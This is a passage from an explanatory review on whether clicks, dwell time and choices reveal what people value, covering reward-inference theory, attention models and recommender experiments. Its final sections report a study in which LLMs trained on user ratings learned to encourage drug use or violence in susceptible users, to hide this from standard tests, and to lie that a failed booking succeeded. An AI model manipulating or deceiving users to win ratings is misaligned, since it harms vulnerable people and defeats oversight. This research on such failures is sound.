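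Observing more clicks wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the user would open on every possible page. Experiments help only if we also assume limits on what the user's habits can be. If the app shows the cake in a dull photograph and the user still opens it, he isn't just opening bright photographs, but he may have a habit of opening cakes.

Separating goals from habits of attention involves more than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where many rewards fit the same behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists observing people in extra environments as one way to narrow down those rewards. That works if the observer already knows how people turn rewards into choices, but here that is unknown.

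### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't favour the man who likes cake over the man who always opens what he wants least, although it seems as if it should.

They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward that explain the man's clicks also generate them, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the clicks alone. But a few extra lines turn a program for the clicks into a complete explanation. The explanation could be a planner that always produces these clicks, with a reward of zero for everything. Or it could be that he chooses perfectly and wants only to click where he clicks. These empty explanations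 are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

A realistic account of the man is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of his biases is and when it applies. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would need to include such details. The clicks alone don't supply them, since people disagree about what counts as a bias and sometimes change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture that a realistic account is longer with examples, but they don't prove it.

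The reversed explanation doesn't depend on that conjecture. We can take any account of the man and put a minus sign in front of his rewards and another in front of his planner. The first reverses what he wants, and the second makes him act as though his wants were reversed again. The changes cancel out, so his clicks stay the same, and the program grows by only a few characters. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite. These claims hold in any programming language where operations like adding a minus sign are short, but not in every language, since one could invent a language in which the true account is a single character.

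People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and a machine would also need some to infer what people want.

### Assuming that people are roughly sensible

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well modest assumptions of this kind work. One of their examples is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that assumes noisy rationality can't tell that the student underestimated the work, and might conclude that the student wanted to finish even later.

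Shah and colleagues wanted a program to learn such biases from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the program is given the person's rewards for some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. Under the first option, the program learns a model of how the person plans from the tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others. Under the second, it starts with a model of perfect planning and adjusts that model and its estimate of the rewards together.

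They tested both versions on simulated people moving around mazes with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some of these people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some underestimated or overestimated their chance of slipping off course. Counting versions with and without random errors, there were 12 kinds of people. The program inferred the rewards and then planned the best route for those rewards. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward that this route earned, averaged over the 12 kinds.

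| Model of how the person plans | Share of best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect | 67% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 3% |

Either assumption was enough to make learning the planner better than assuming a fixed one. The version with neither assumption inferred nearly worthless rewards, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. For simulated people with no bias, it predicted 72% of moves in rearranged mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. A developer who chose between these two by testing them on held-out behaviour would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

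Learning the planner also introduced inaccuracy, because the program used a neural network that could only approximate planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed nearly perfect choices, the score for unbiased, error-free people rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. However, the exact calculation scored only 9% when the same people sometimes made random errors, so its advantage depended on having the right model of those errors.

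All these people were simulated, and the assumptions are harder to defend for browsing. Assuming that the man with the recipe app is close to optimal rules out that he opens what he wants least, but it also favours concluding that he wants cake, even if bright photographs keep distracting him from the lentils. The other approach is to learn his habits when his goal is known, such as when he looks up how long to boil an egg, and use them to interpret what he does when he is just looking around. But Shah and colleagues warn that people's biases may differ between tasks, and the time White and Kelly's students kept pages open did vary greatly with the task.

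### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

No model of human habits will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred values. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming noisy rationality when a simulated person had some other bias reduced the accuracy of the inferred reward much more than the bias itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes the person saw both concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. An observer could make the same mistake about a recipe that someone never saw because it was below the bottom of the screen.

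Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case, a nearly correct model of someone's behaviour can still produce a very wrong reward. When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, the model can be as close as we like to their real behaviour in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward can be more than half of the largest possible value.

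The proof gives the person a quirk at exactly the actions in the data. For example, they might be a billion times more likely to choose actions in a tiny range around the one they took, but only if their true reward has a certain extreme value. If the range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. But it makes the observed action overwhelming evidence for the extreme value, and an observer who doesn't know about the quirk misses that evidence. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the data so precisely.

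Hong and colleagues also found a condition that prevents such disasters. Roughly, as someone's reward for something increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. A stronger mathematical version of this condition, *strong log-concavity*, gives

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · (average error in the model of the person)

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The error in the model is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Halving it halves the limit on the reward error.

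Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people with false beliefs or short-sighted plans, and on ten real people playing a version of the video game *Lunar Lander*. The unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and gradually mixed it into a model of near-perfect play. As the model became more like the players, the inferred position became more accurate.

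Ordinary browsing can break the condition. Someone who dislikes lasagne skips the recipe, someone who quite likes lasagne opens it, and someone who makes lasagne every month skips it because they know it by heart. As people's liking for lasagne increases, they become less likely to skip the recipe and then more likely again. A model that leaves out familiarity could therefore be right about most people and badly wrong about those who like lasagne most. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the right model of a person would identify the reward, so their encouraging results don't count against Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

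### Attention that varies from pair to pair

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studied a narrower version of the problem, in which people compare two options and only two kinds of habit matter:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β · (R_A − R_B)

The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. They are 0 when people choose each option half the time and 1 when they choose A 73% of the time. R is the value a person would give an option after considering everything relevant. The *default* η is a tendency to choose one option regardless of its value, perhaps because it comes first or looks familiar. The multiplier β, which can't be negative, measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice, given how much attention the person pays to this pair. With no default and the same β for every pair, this is the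 Boltzmann formula for two options.

Xing bases the formula on *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which attention takes effort and people direct it where it is most worthwhile. The formula follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions, and Xing uses the formula as an approximation elsewhere.

Some defaults can't be detected from how well a reward model fits. If an attractive photograph adds the same amount to a recipe's log odds of being chosen in every comparison, a Bradley–Terry model will fit the choices perfectly by adding that amount to the recipe's reward.

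Uneven attention causes a different error, which Xing demonstrates with three options. Suppose recipes A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to someone, and there are no defaults. A's advantages are in its method, which people rarely read closely, but anyone can see from the photographs that B is better than C. The table uses a small number ε for the amount of attention and gives percentages for ε = 0.1.

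| Pair | True gap | Attention (β) | Log odds | Chooses the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 52% | 48% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 52% | 57% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 62% | 58% |

The person chooses the better recipe more often than not in every pair. But a Bradley–Terry model gives each recipe a single score, and no three scores fit these log odds. If A scores ε more than B and B scores 5ε more than C, then A must score 6ε more than C, but the observed log odds of choosing A over C are only ε.

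The model therefore looks for the best compromise. If C's score is 0, A's is x and B's is y, and each pair is equally common, then for small ε the best fit nearly minimises

(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, which puts B above A. B's easy win over C raises its score, while the close result between A and C keeps A's score down. The order is still wrong for values of ε as large as 0.4, and more data would only increase the model's confidence in it.

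### Close differences and hidden ones

Uneven attention matters because a nearly even split between two options has two possible explanations. If someone chooses soup over pie 57% of the time, the log odds are about 0.3. With no default, soup may be worth 0.3 points more to a person who attends fully to the difference (β = 1), or 3 points more to a person whose choice reflects only a tenth of it (β = 0.1). Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A standard reward model treats both as a small difference in value. A fluent chatbot answer with a subtle error could therefore lose by only a small margin because the error is hard to notice, even if it matters a lot.

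Choices alone can't settle which explanation is right. For any rewards and any amounts of attention we care to propose, we can set

η = observed log odds − β · (proposed difference in reward)

and the formula will fit perfectly. We could even claim that pie is worth 5 points more than soup, as long as a default of 5.3 in favour of soup makes up for it. A larger neural network or more choices of the same kind won't help. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, with the planner reduced to a default and a multiplier.

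If we can rule out defaults, choices show which option in each pair is better, but not by how much. In the three-recipe example, counting which recipe wins each pair would give the right order, and the error comes from fitting one set of scores to all the results. But defaults are hard to rule out in a log full of eye-catching photographs.

Low attention also makes choices much less informative. Suppose there is no default and we know that two options differ by one point. We want to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. According to Xing's lower bound, we need at least 4 choices if β is 1 and at least 325 if β is 0.1. If β is 0, no number of choices is enough.

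Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. The test measured how far the log odds were from summing to zero around loops such as A, B, C and back to A. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The mismatch around loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance if a single set of scores explained the votes (p = 0.008). So no single set of scores fully explains the votes, although the best one comes close. Uneven attention could be the cause, but so could combining votes from different people on different questions. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models (p = 0.06).

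### What response times and gaze add

To examine attention more directly, Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. They had to pick the bar closer to a target angle, while the experimenters recorded their response times and where they looked. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference between the bars, which could be up to three steps in either direction.

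Each step of this difference added between 0.45 and 2.70 to the log odds of choosing the better bar, depending on the person. At a difference of one step, the least responsive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most responsive about 94%. An observer who assumed the same β for everyone would conclude that the difference mattered six times as much to the most responsive person as to the least. Some of this variation may come from eyesight or effort instead of attention.

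A single choice provided 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better (one bit would settle an even yes-or-no question), but almost none (0.0001 bits) about how much better. Response time provided 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is still very little for one choice but can add up over many. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

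For a given difference between the bars, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing the bar to 71%, nearly the effect of increasing the real difference by one step. But nobody controlled where people looked, and they may have looked longer at a bar because they were already leaning towards it. Choosing between the bars also had a correct answer, unlike choosing between recipes.

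Xing suggests that response times could help to separate close comparisons from hidden ones. The experiment doesn't test this, because the differences between the bars were in plain view. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simpler relative of the attentional drift-diffusion model that leaves out gaze. If r is the strength of the preference and a is how much evidence the person requires before deciding, then

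P(choosing the preferred option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average response time = a · tanh(ar) / r

where tanh(ar) is the probability of choosing the preferred option minus the probability of choosing the other. Choices alone reveal only the product of a and r. Adding response times separates them, as with the first two cooks in this table, who are choosing between soup and pie.

| Cook | Difference in value | Share of it taken in | Evidence required (a) | Chooses soup | Average time |
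|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Second | 0.25 | 100% | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |
| Third | 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |

The second cook is more cautious than the first and has a weaker preference, and so chooses more slowly. The third cares as much as the first but takes in only half of the difference, and so looks exactly like the second. Response times can therefore separate caution from the strength of the evidence a person takes in, but they can't show how much evidence the person missed.

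Timing can still correct other mistakes. Suppose someone prefers soup by 1 point on 60% of evenings and pie by 3 points on the other 40%. They choose soup more often, but on average pie is worth 0.6 points more to them. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) notes that choices alone can't rule out such lopsided tastes. But if strong preferences lead to fast choices, this person will choose pie quickly. The paper proves that soup must be the better option on average if people choose it more than half the time and their choices of pie aren't too much faster. When soup is chosen 60% of the time, this condition requires that the fraction of all pie choices made by any given moment never exceed 1.5 times the fraction of all soup choices made by then.

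Response times also have to be comparable. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that timing can reveal a group's average preference even if each person makes only one choice, but it assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide. In a test on 98 people choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, the method's estimate had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. Choices alone already reached about 0.993, which left little room for improvement. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption by comparing response times only within similar groups, such as choices by the same person. With simulated response times, its method needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well.

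### From pairs to pages

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to any behaviour, including scrolling and lingering. Xing's results are about people who must choose between two options they can see, but the conclusion that choices can't separate value, attention and defaults applies even more strongly to a browsing log, where people can also skip everything and may not have seen every item. The wrong ranking could also carry over if a developer turned clicks and skips into pairs and trained a Bradley–Terry model on them.

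The timing results are harder to apply to exploration logs. In a forced choice, a fast response suggests a strong preference, but logs usually measure how long someone stays on an item after choosing to open it, and developers treat a long stay as a sign of interest. The time before a click is closer to a response time, but it includes scrolling and reading about other items. The figure of 0.91 for an extra second of looking is specific to the bars and shouldn't be used to interpret gaze on a page of recipes.

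Economists have studied choices from longer lists in which people may overlook some options. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) discusses a model in which perfectly consistent choices reveal no preferences, because a person may have noticed only what they chose. Inconsistent choices can be more informative. Suppose someone picks stew from a menu of stew, soup and pie, but picks pie when soup is removed. If removing an unnoticed dish can't affect what they notice, they must have noticed the soup on the first menu and still chosen the stew, so they prefer stew to soup.

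Changes to the items can also reveal what people overlook. Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, start from a symmetry that holds when people consider every option. Making a stew ten minutes slower to cook should move as many people to a curry as the same delay to the curry would move to the stew. But suppose many people read the stew first, at the top of the page, and look further only if it seems too slow. A slower stew sends some of them to the curry, but those who stop at the stew never notice a slower curry. The difference between the two effects shows how often people look further. In a laboratory experiment, Abaluck and Adams recovered both what people considered and what they preferred from their final choices alone. They also applied the method to hotel bookings on Expedia. The method needs many choices under varied conditions, so it is better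 suited to a population than to one person's browsing session.

Another approach is to vary how hard it is to pay attention while tastes stay the same. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) compared choices when the options were easier or harder to consider. The options people considered changed with the difficulty, but the data were consistent with stable preferences. The estimates required assumptions about the form of both attention and preferences, so this approach also depends on a model of people.

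Suppose an app shows the soup with the larger photograph half the time and the pie with it the other half, and the photograph is the only source of a default. Under Xing's formula, the log odds of choosing soup are β · (R_soup − R_pie) + η in one arrangement and β · (R_soup − R_pie) − η in the other. Averaging them removes the default, η, but leaves attention, β, multiplied by the difference in value. To separate those two, the app would need a pair with a known difference in value, as the experimenters had with the bars, and the person would have to pay equal attention to both pairs. Alternatively, the app could ask the person to read both recipes carefully and say which they prefer.

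## Does what holds people's attention reflect what they value?

Even if a recipe app could measure exactly how strongly each dish attracts each user, it could still serve them badly. For example, it might recommend beef over lentils to a man who is more drawn to beef but has decided to eat less meat. Attention is a good guide to values only if people are mostly drawn to things they would also choose on reflection.

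### Two selves sharing one user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare browsing to eating crisps at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may want the host to refill it or to take it away, and the host can't tell which from how many crisps the guest has eaten.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another one, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While it is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and each item also costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost W each, and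 the user can't leave until the impulsive self lets go. On average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) is the number of items the user views after they stop benefiting. The reflective self anticipates this, so the user never opens the app if welfare would be negative. The table shows the results when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
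|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Even harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A session of eight items can leave the user with a welfare of 2 or of 8, and a developer who sees only the session's length can't tell which. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if p is the only thing a developer can change, the value of p that maximises time on the app leaves the user with no benefit. If p goes any higher, the user stops using the app, and the developer sees usage collapse suddenly after a long run of apparent success.

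People find it hard to put down things they enjoy, so content that is hard to put down isn't always bad. Suppose the value of each item rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, welfare rises from 5 to 6. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the session is nearly 14 items long. Longer sessions therefore go with higher welfare only up to a point, and session lengths don't reveal where that point is.

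In this model, opening the app is better evidence of value than staying in it, because only the reflective self decides whether to visit. But a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something, and real people also open apps out of habit.

The model treats the reflective self's wants as the user's real ones. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) leaves that question more open. In its model, people choose according to a weighted mix of an item's *enrichment* (what they genuinely want from it) and its *temptation*, both of which vary from person to person. A click can therefore come from high enrichment or high temptation.

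### What people say about posts that engage them

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the posts people engage with on Twitter, now called X, differ from the posts they say they want to see. Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter would have shown them and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The users then read all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

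Although Twitter's ranking learns from a great deal of behaviour, people liked its selection only slightly better overall than the latest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political posts that Twitter selected were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its selection as a whole made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. So, at least for politics, the ranking kept people on the site longer without giving them the posts they said they preferred. The ranking combined many signals, so the audit can't show how well lingering alone reflects what people value.

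Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's feed with people's values rather than with their wishes about particular posts. They studied 715 American users in autumn 2024. A language model labelled each post in the users' feeds with whichever of 19 basic values it expressed, such as tradition or caring. The researchers then compared how the values ranked for each user with how they ranked in what the user followed, saw and did. In the table, 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly and −1 that one was the exact reverse of the other.

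| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Following, reposting and liking all fit people's values fairly well. Replying doesn't, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so people who argue with posts they hate may see more of them. Epstein and colleagues didn't test this explanation experimentally, and their data on likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people. In a replication, the figure for promoted posts was slightly positive among Republicans (0.04) and still negative among Democrats (−0.20). The study didn't measure lingering, but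 a long look takes even less deliberation than an angry reply, so there is little reason to expect lingering to match people's values as well as reposting does.

The gap between what holds people's attention and what they value may be wider for news. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange a news feed for themselves. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than random feeds did. However, people choosing news for a study may pick what they think they ought to read.

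### Recommending what people would rather want

Surveys like these don't show how people would fare if a recommender followed their judgements instead of their behaviour. *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) tested this on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Each of 1,508 users got one of six recommenders for at least a month. One ranked films by the user's predicted star rating. Another ranked them by the chance that the user would click on them, add them to a wish list or give them at least four stars.

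| | Ranked by predicted rating | Ranked by predicted action |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Further pages browsed per user | 42 | 73 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.89 | 3.03 |

The action-based recommender drew about twice as many positive actions as the other and more than twice as many negative ones (low ratings and clicks on "not interested"), but user satisfaction did not reliably differ between the two. Across the whole experiment, users who browsed more pages were less satisfied, which suggests that some of the extra browsing was fruitless searching. Only about 60 people per recommender answered each survey question, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. The actions also included high ratings, so this was not a test of purely implicit feedback.

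In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they would *actually* want to read various news articles and how much they would *ideally* want to. They trained a separate model to predict each kind of answer, then used the models to recommend an article to new participants. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles. The figures are averages on a seven-point scale, except for the share who chose the article.

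| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, and the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the scandals more but thought the tips did them more good. They were also willing to pay slightly more for the service that recommended by ideal preference. These results show that the two kinds of preference differ, but not which one an app should follow. Each person read only one article, and someone who says they ought to read about pensions will probably also say afterwards that it was time well spent, even if they never save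 more as a result.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, followed far fewer people, but for longer. Fifteen people used YouTube Shorts for ten days with a browser extension that adjusted the feed to preferences they had written down. For some participants, the extension also asked short questions between videos and suggested preferences based on what they had been watching. The others had to remember to update their preferences themselves and hardly ever did.

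| | With questions and suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Based on these averages, people who weren't asked the questions spent only about 4% longer on a video they wanted than on any other, so their watch time barely indicated which videos they wanted. With the questions, people spent about 46% longer, perhaps because being reminded of their goals changed how they watched. But with groups this small, a few unusual people or some differences in video length could produce the same figures.

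### The case for trusting behaviour

The studies above judge behaviour against what people say. Economists have traditionally treated behaviour as the standard instead. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not predict what people do, and that people may give the answers they think a researcher wants to hear. People can also state a preference without giving anything up, whereas spending an hour on a video means giving up other uses of that hour.

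Some stated preferences are also aspirations that people don't really intend to live by. A woman may ask for more documentaries every January and never finish one. An app that followed her request would bore her all year, and the request isn't obviously a better guide to what she values than the comedies she watches in March. The lower enjoyment in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment is a real drawback of following ideals.

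Reflection also doesn't always lead people to ask for better things. From the roughly twenty posts each user had rated, Milli and colleagues picked the ten the user most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool of posts was small, and Twitter had chosen half of it for engagement, so a wider choice might have led to a different result.

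People often can't say what they want because they don't know what exists or haven't thought about it. What they say also depends on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. A feed based on a structured form did no better than the baseline. Behaviour can reveal an interest before the person has a name for it. Barua and colleagues relied on this when they showed people summaries of their own viewing. Someone who sees that they have watched a dozen videos of traditional craftsmen may recognise an interest they wouldn't have thought to list.

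Behaviour can also reflect a taste that lasts when the feed changes. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found experimentally that users whose feeds contained less toxic content shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they did see. If they had shared toxic posts only in reaction to a feed full of them, we would expect that proportion to fall. The effect was largest for the users who had been most drawn to toxic posts before the experiment. Their behaviour seems to show something stable about them, though perhaps not something they would defend, as with the students who kept choosing to look at violent pictures.

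### What choices leave out

*Revealed preference* theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, infers what people prefer from what they choose over the alternatives. Many economists later equated preference with consistent choice. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected that the same choice can come from different motives. Someone may help a stranger because the stranger's suffering upsets them, which Sen called *sympathy*, or because they think it is right even though it makes them no happier, which he called *commitment*. A man who cooks lentils out of commitment may enjoy them less than beef. His choice of lentils reflects what he values more than what he enjoys, while the time he spends looking at beef recipes may mainly reflect what he enjoys.

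Sen later pointed out that what people choose can also depend on what the other options mean. A polite guest will take an apple if the bowl holds two, but not if it is the last one. Judged only by these choices, the guest seems to have reversed their preference between an apple and nothing, although their tastes and manners have stayed the same.

A defender of revealed preference can reply that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, so the guest is consistent. But an observer has to know about manners already to describe the options that way. And if any difference between two situations can count as a different option, then some set of preferences will fit any behaviour, which is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Another reply is that economists need revealed preferences only to predict choices, not to measure how well people's lives are going. That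 is a fair defence of the theory as a forecasting tool, but it doesn't support the claim that an app benefits people by promoting whatever they click on.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extends this criticism to AI. It uses the term *preferentism* for a group of common views, including the view that an AI system serves a person well if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. The paper argues that preferences come from values and reasons, and that a ranking of outcomes leaves those reasons out. Some values may also have no common scale, so no single reward number could represent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected could agree on. Under such a standard, a recipe app might have to respect a user's chosen diet no matter how many beef recipes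 the user opened.

Supporters of the preference-based approach, such as Stuart Russell, already accept that preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour. They could answer much of the criticism by aiming for what people would prefer if they were well informed and had time to think. An agreed standard might also rule out the beef, but the app would still have to pick one of forty lentil dishes, and for that it needs to know what this person likes. The standard also risks paternalism, since whoever writes it may overrule the user. Still, when the evidence is mostly attention, an agreed standard has the advantage that the app doesn't have to infer a whole set of values from the user's browsing. It can use lingering to choose between lentil dishes without using it to decide whether the user should eat meat.

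### Choosing what people can attend to

An app that uses attention to decide what to show next also affects the evidence it will collect. Suppose a woman opens 60% of the beef recipes she sees and 40% of the lentil ones. Her app starts by showing equal numbers of each, then sets each week's mix in proportion to the previous week's clicks. The ratio of beef to lentils grows by half every week, so beef makes up 88% of her recipes after five weeks and 98% after ten. Her tastes haven't changed, but a developer looking at her clicks would conclude that she cares about little except beef. If the app had divided the clicks by the number of times it showed each kind, beef would have stayed at 60%.

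A brief change can have lasting effects in the same way. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from their new behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this to changes in which categories of content the recommender showed. It adds that a platform could deliberately use temporary changes to discover interests that people have no chance to show in its usual feed.

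### Changing what people want

A recommender can get more clicks by finding out what people want, or by changing what they want to something easier to supply. A recipe app with thousands of pasta dishes and only a few lentil ones would get more clicks if its users came to love pasta. In 2022, Micah Carroll and others showed with simulated users that recommenders trained for long-term engagement have an incentive to shift tastes this way. They proposed penalising a recommender for moving a person's tastes too far from where they would have gone without its influence.

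People are often glad that their tastes have changed, as when a friend gets them to try opera. But it is hard to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences by interacting with a system. Measuring how well the system satisfies those preferences therefore can't show whether it respects them or has shaped them to suit itself, because users would be satisfied in both cases.

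Evidence from real feeds suggests ranking can change attitudes, but not by much in a few months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 participants saw their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, most of which aimed to reduce hostility between political camps. The alternatives reduced hostility by 0.03 standard deviations on average. They also increased the time people spent on X by about 19 seconds a day, although participants reported slightly worse experiences of social media and no change in well-being. The experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers, so a platform that reranked feeds on all devices could have a larger effect.

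Chatbots can influence people more directly because they write their own content. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 and repeatedly retrained it on ratings of its latest answers.

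In one test, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and gave it better ratings if it encouraged them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training. In another test, a chatbot's tool for booking tickets always failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

The researchers had designed these users to reward bad answers, which most real people would not do, so they repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users susceptible. The chatbot learned to identify those users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while everybody else got sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

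Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data barely helped with the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler tactics. For example, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its failures and began asking users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

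These experiments used ratings from simulated users, not dwell time. Williams and colleagues argue that any system trained to maximise an imperfect signal from people has an incentive to influence them. If so, a chatbot trained on reading time might learn to withhold its answer until the last paragraph or to keep lonely users talking, but they didn't test this. Training over longer conversations should give more room for gradual influence, but it produced no more harm than training over one or two turns. The researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

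### Browsing for the algorithm's benefit

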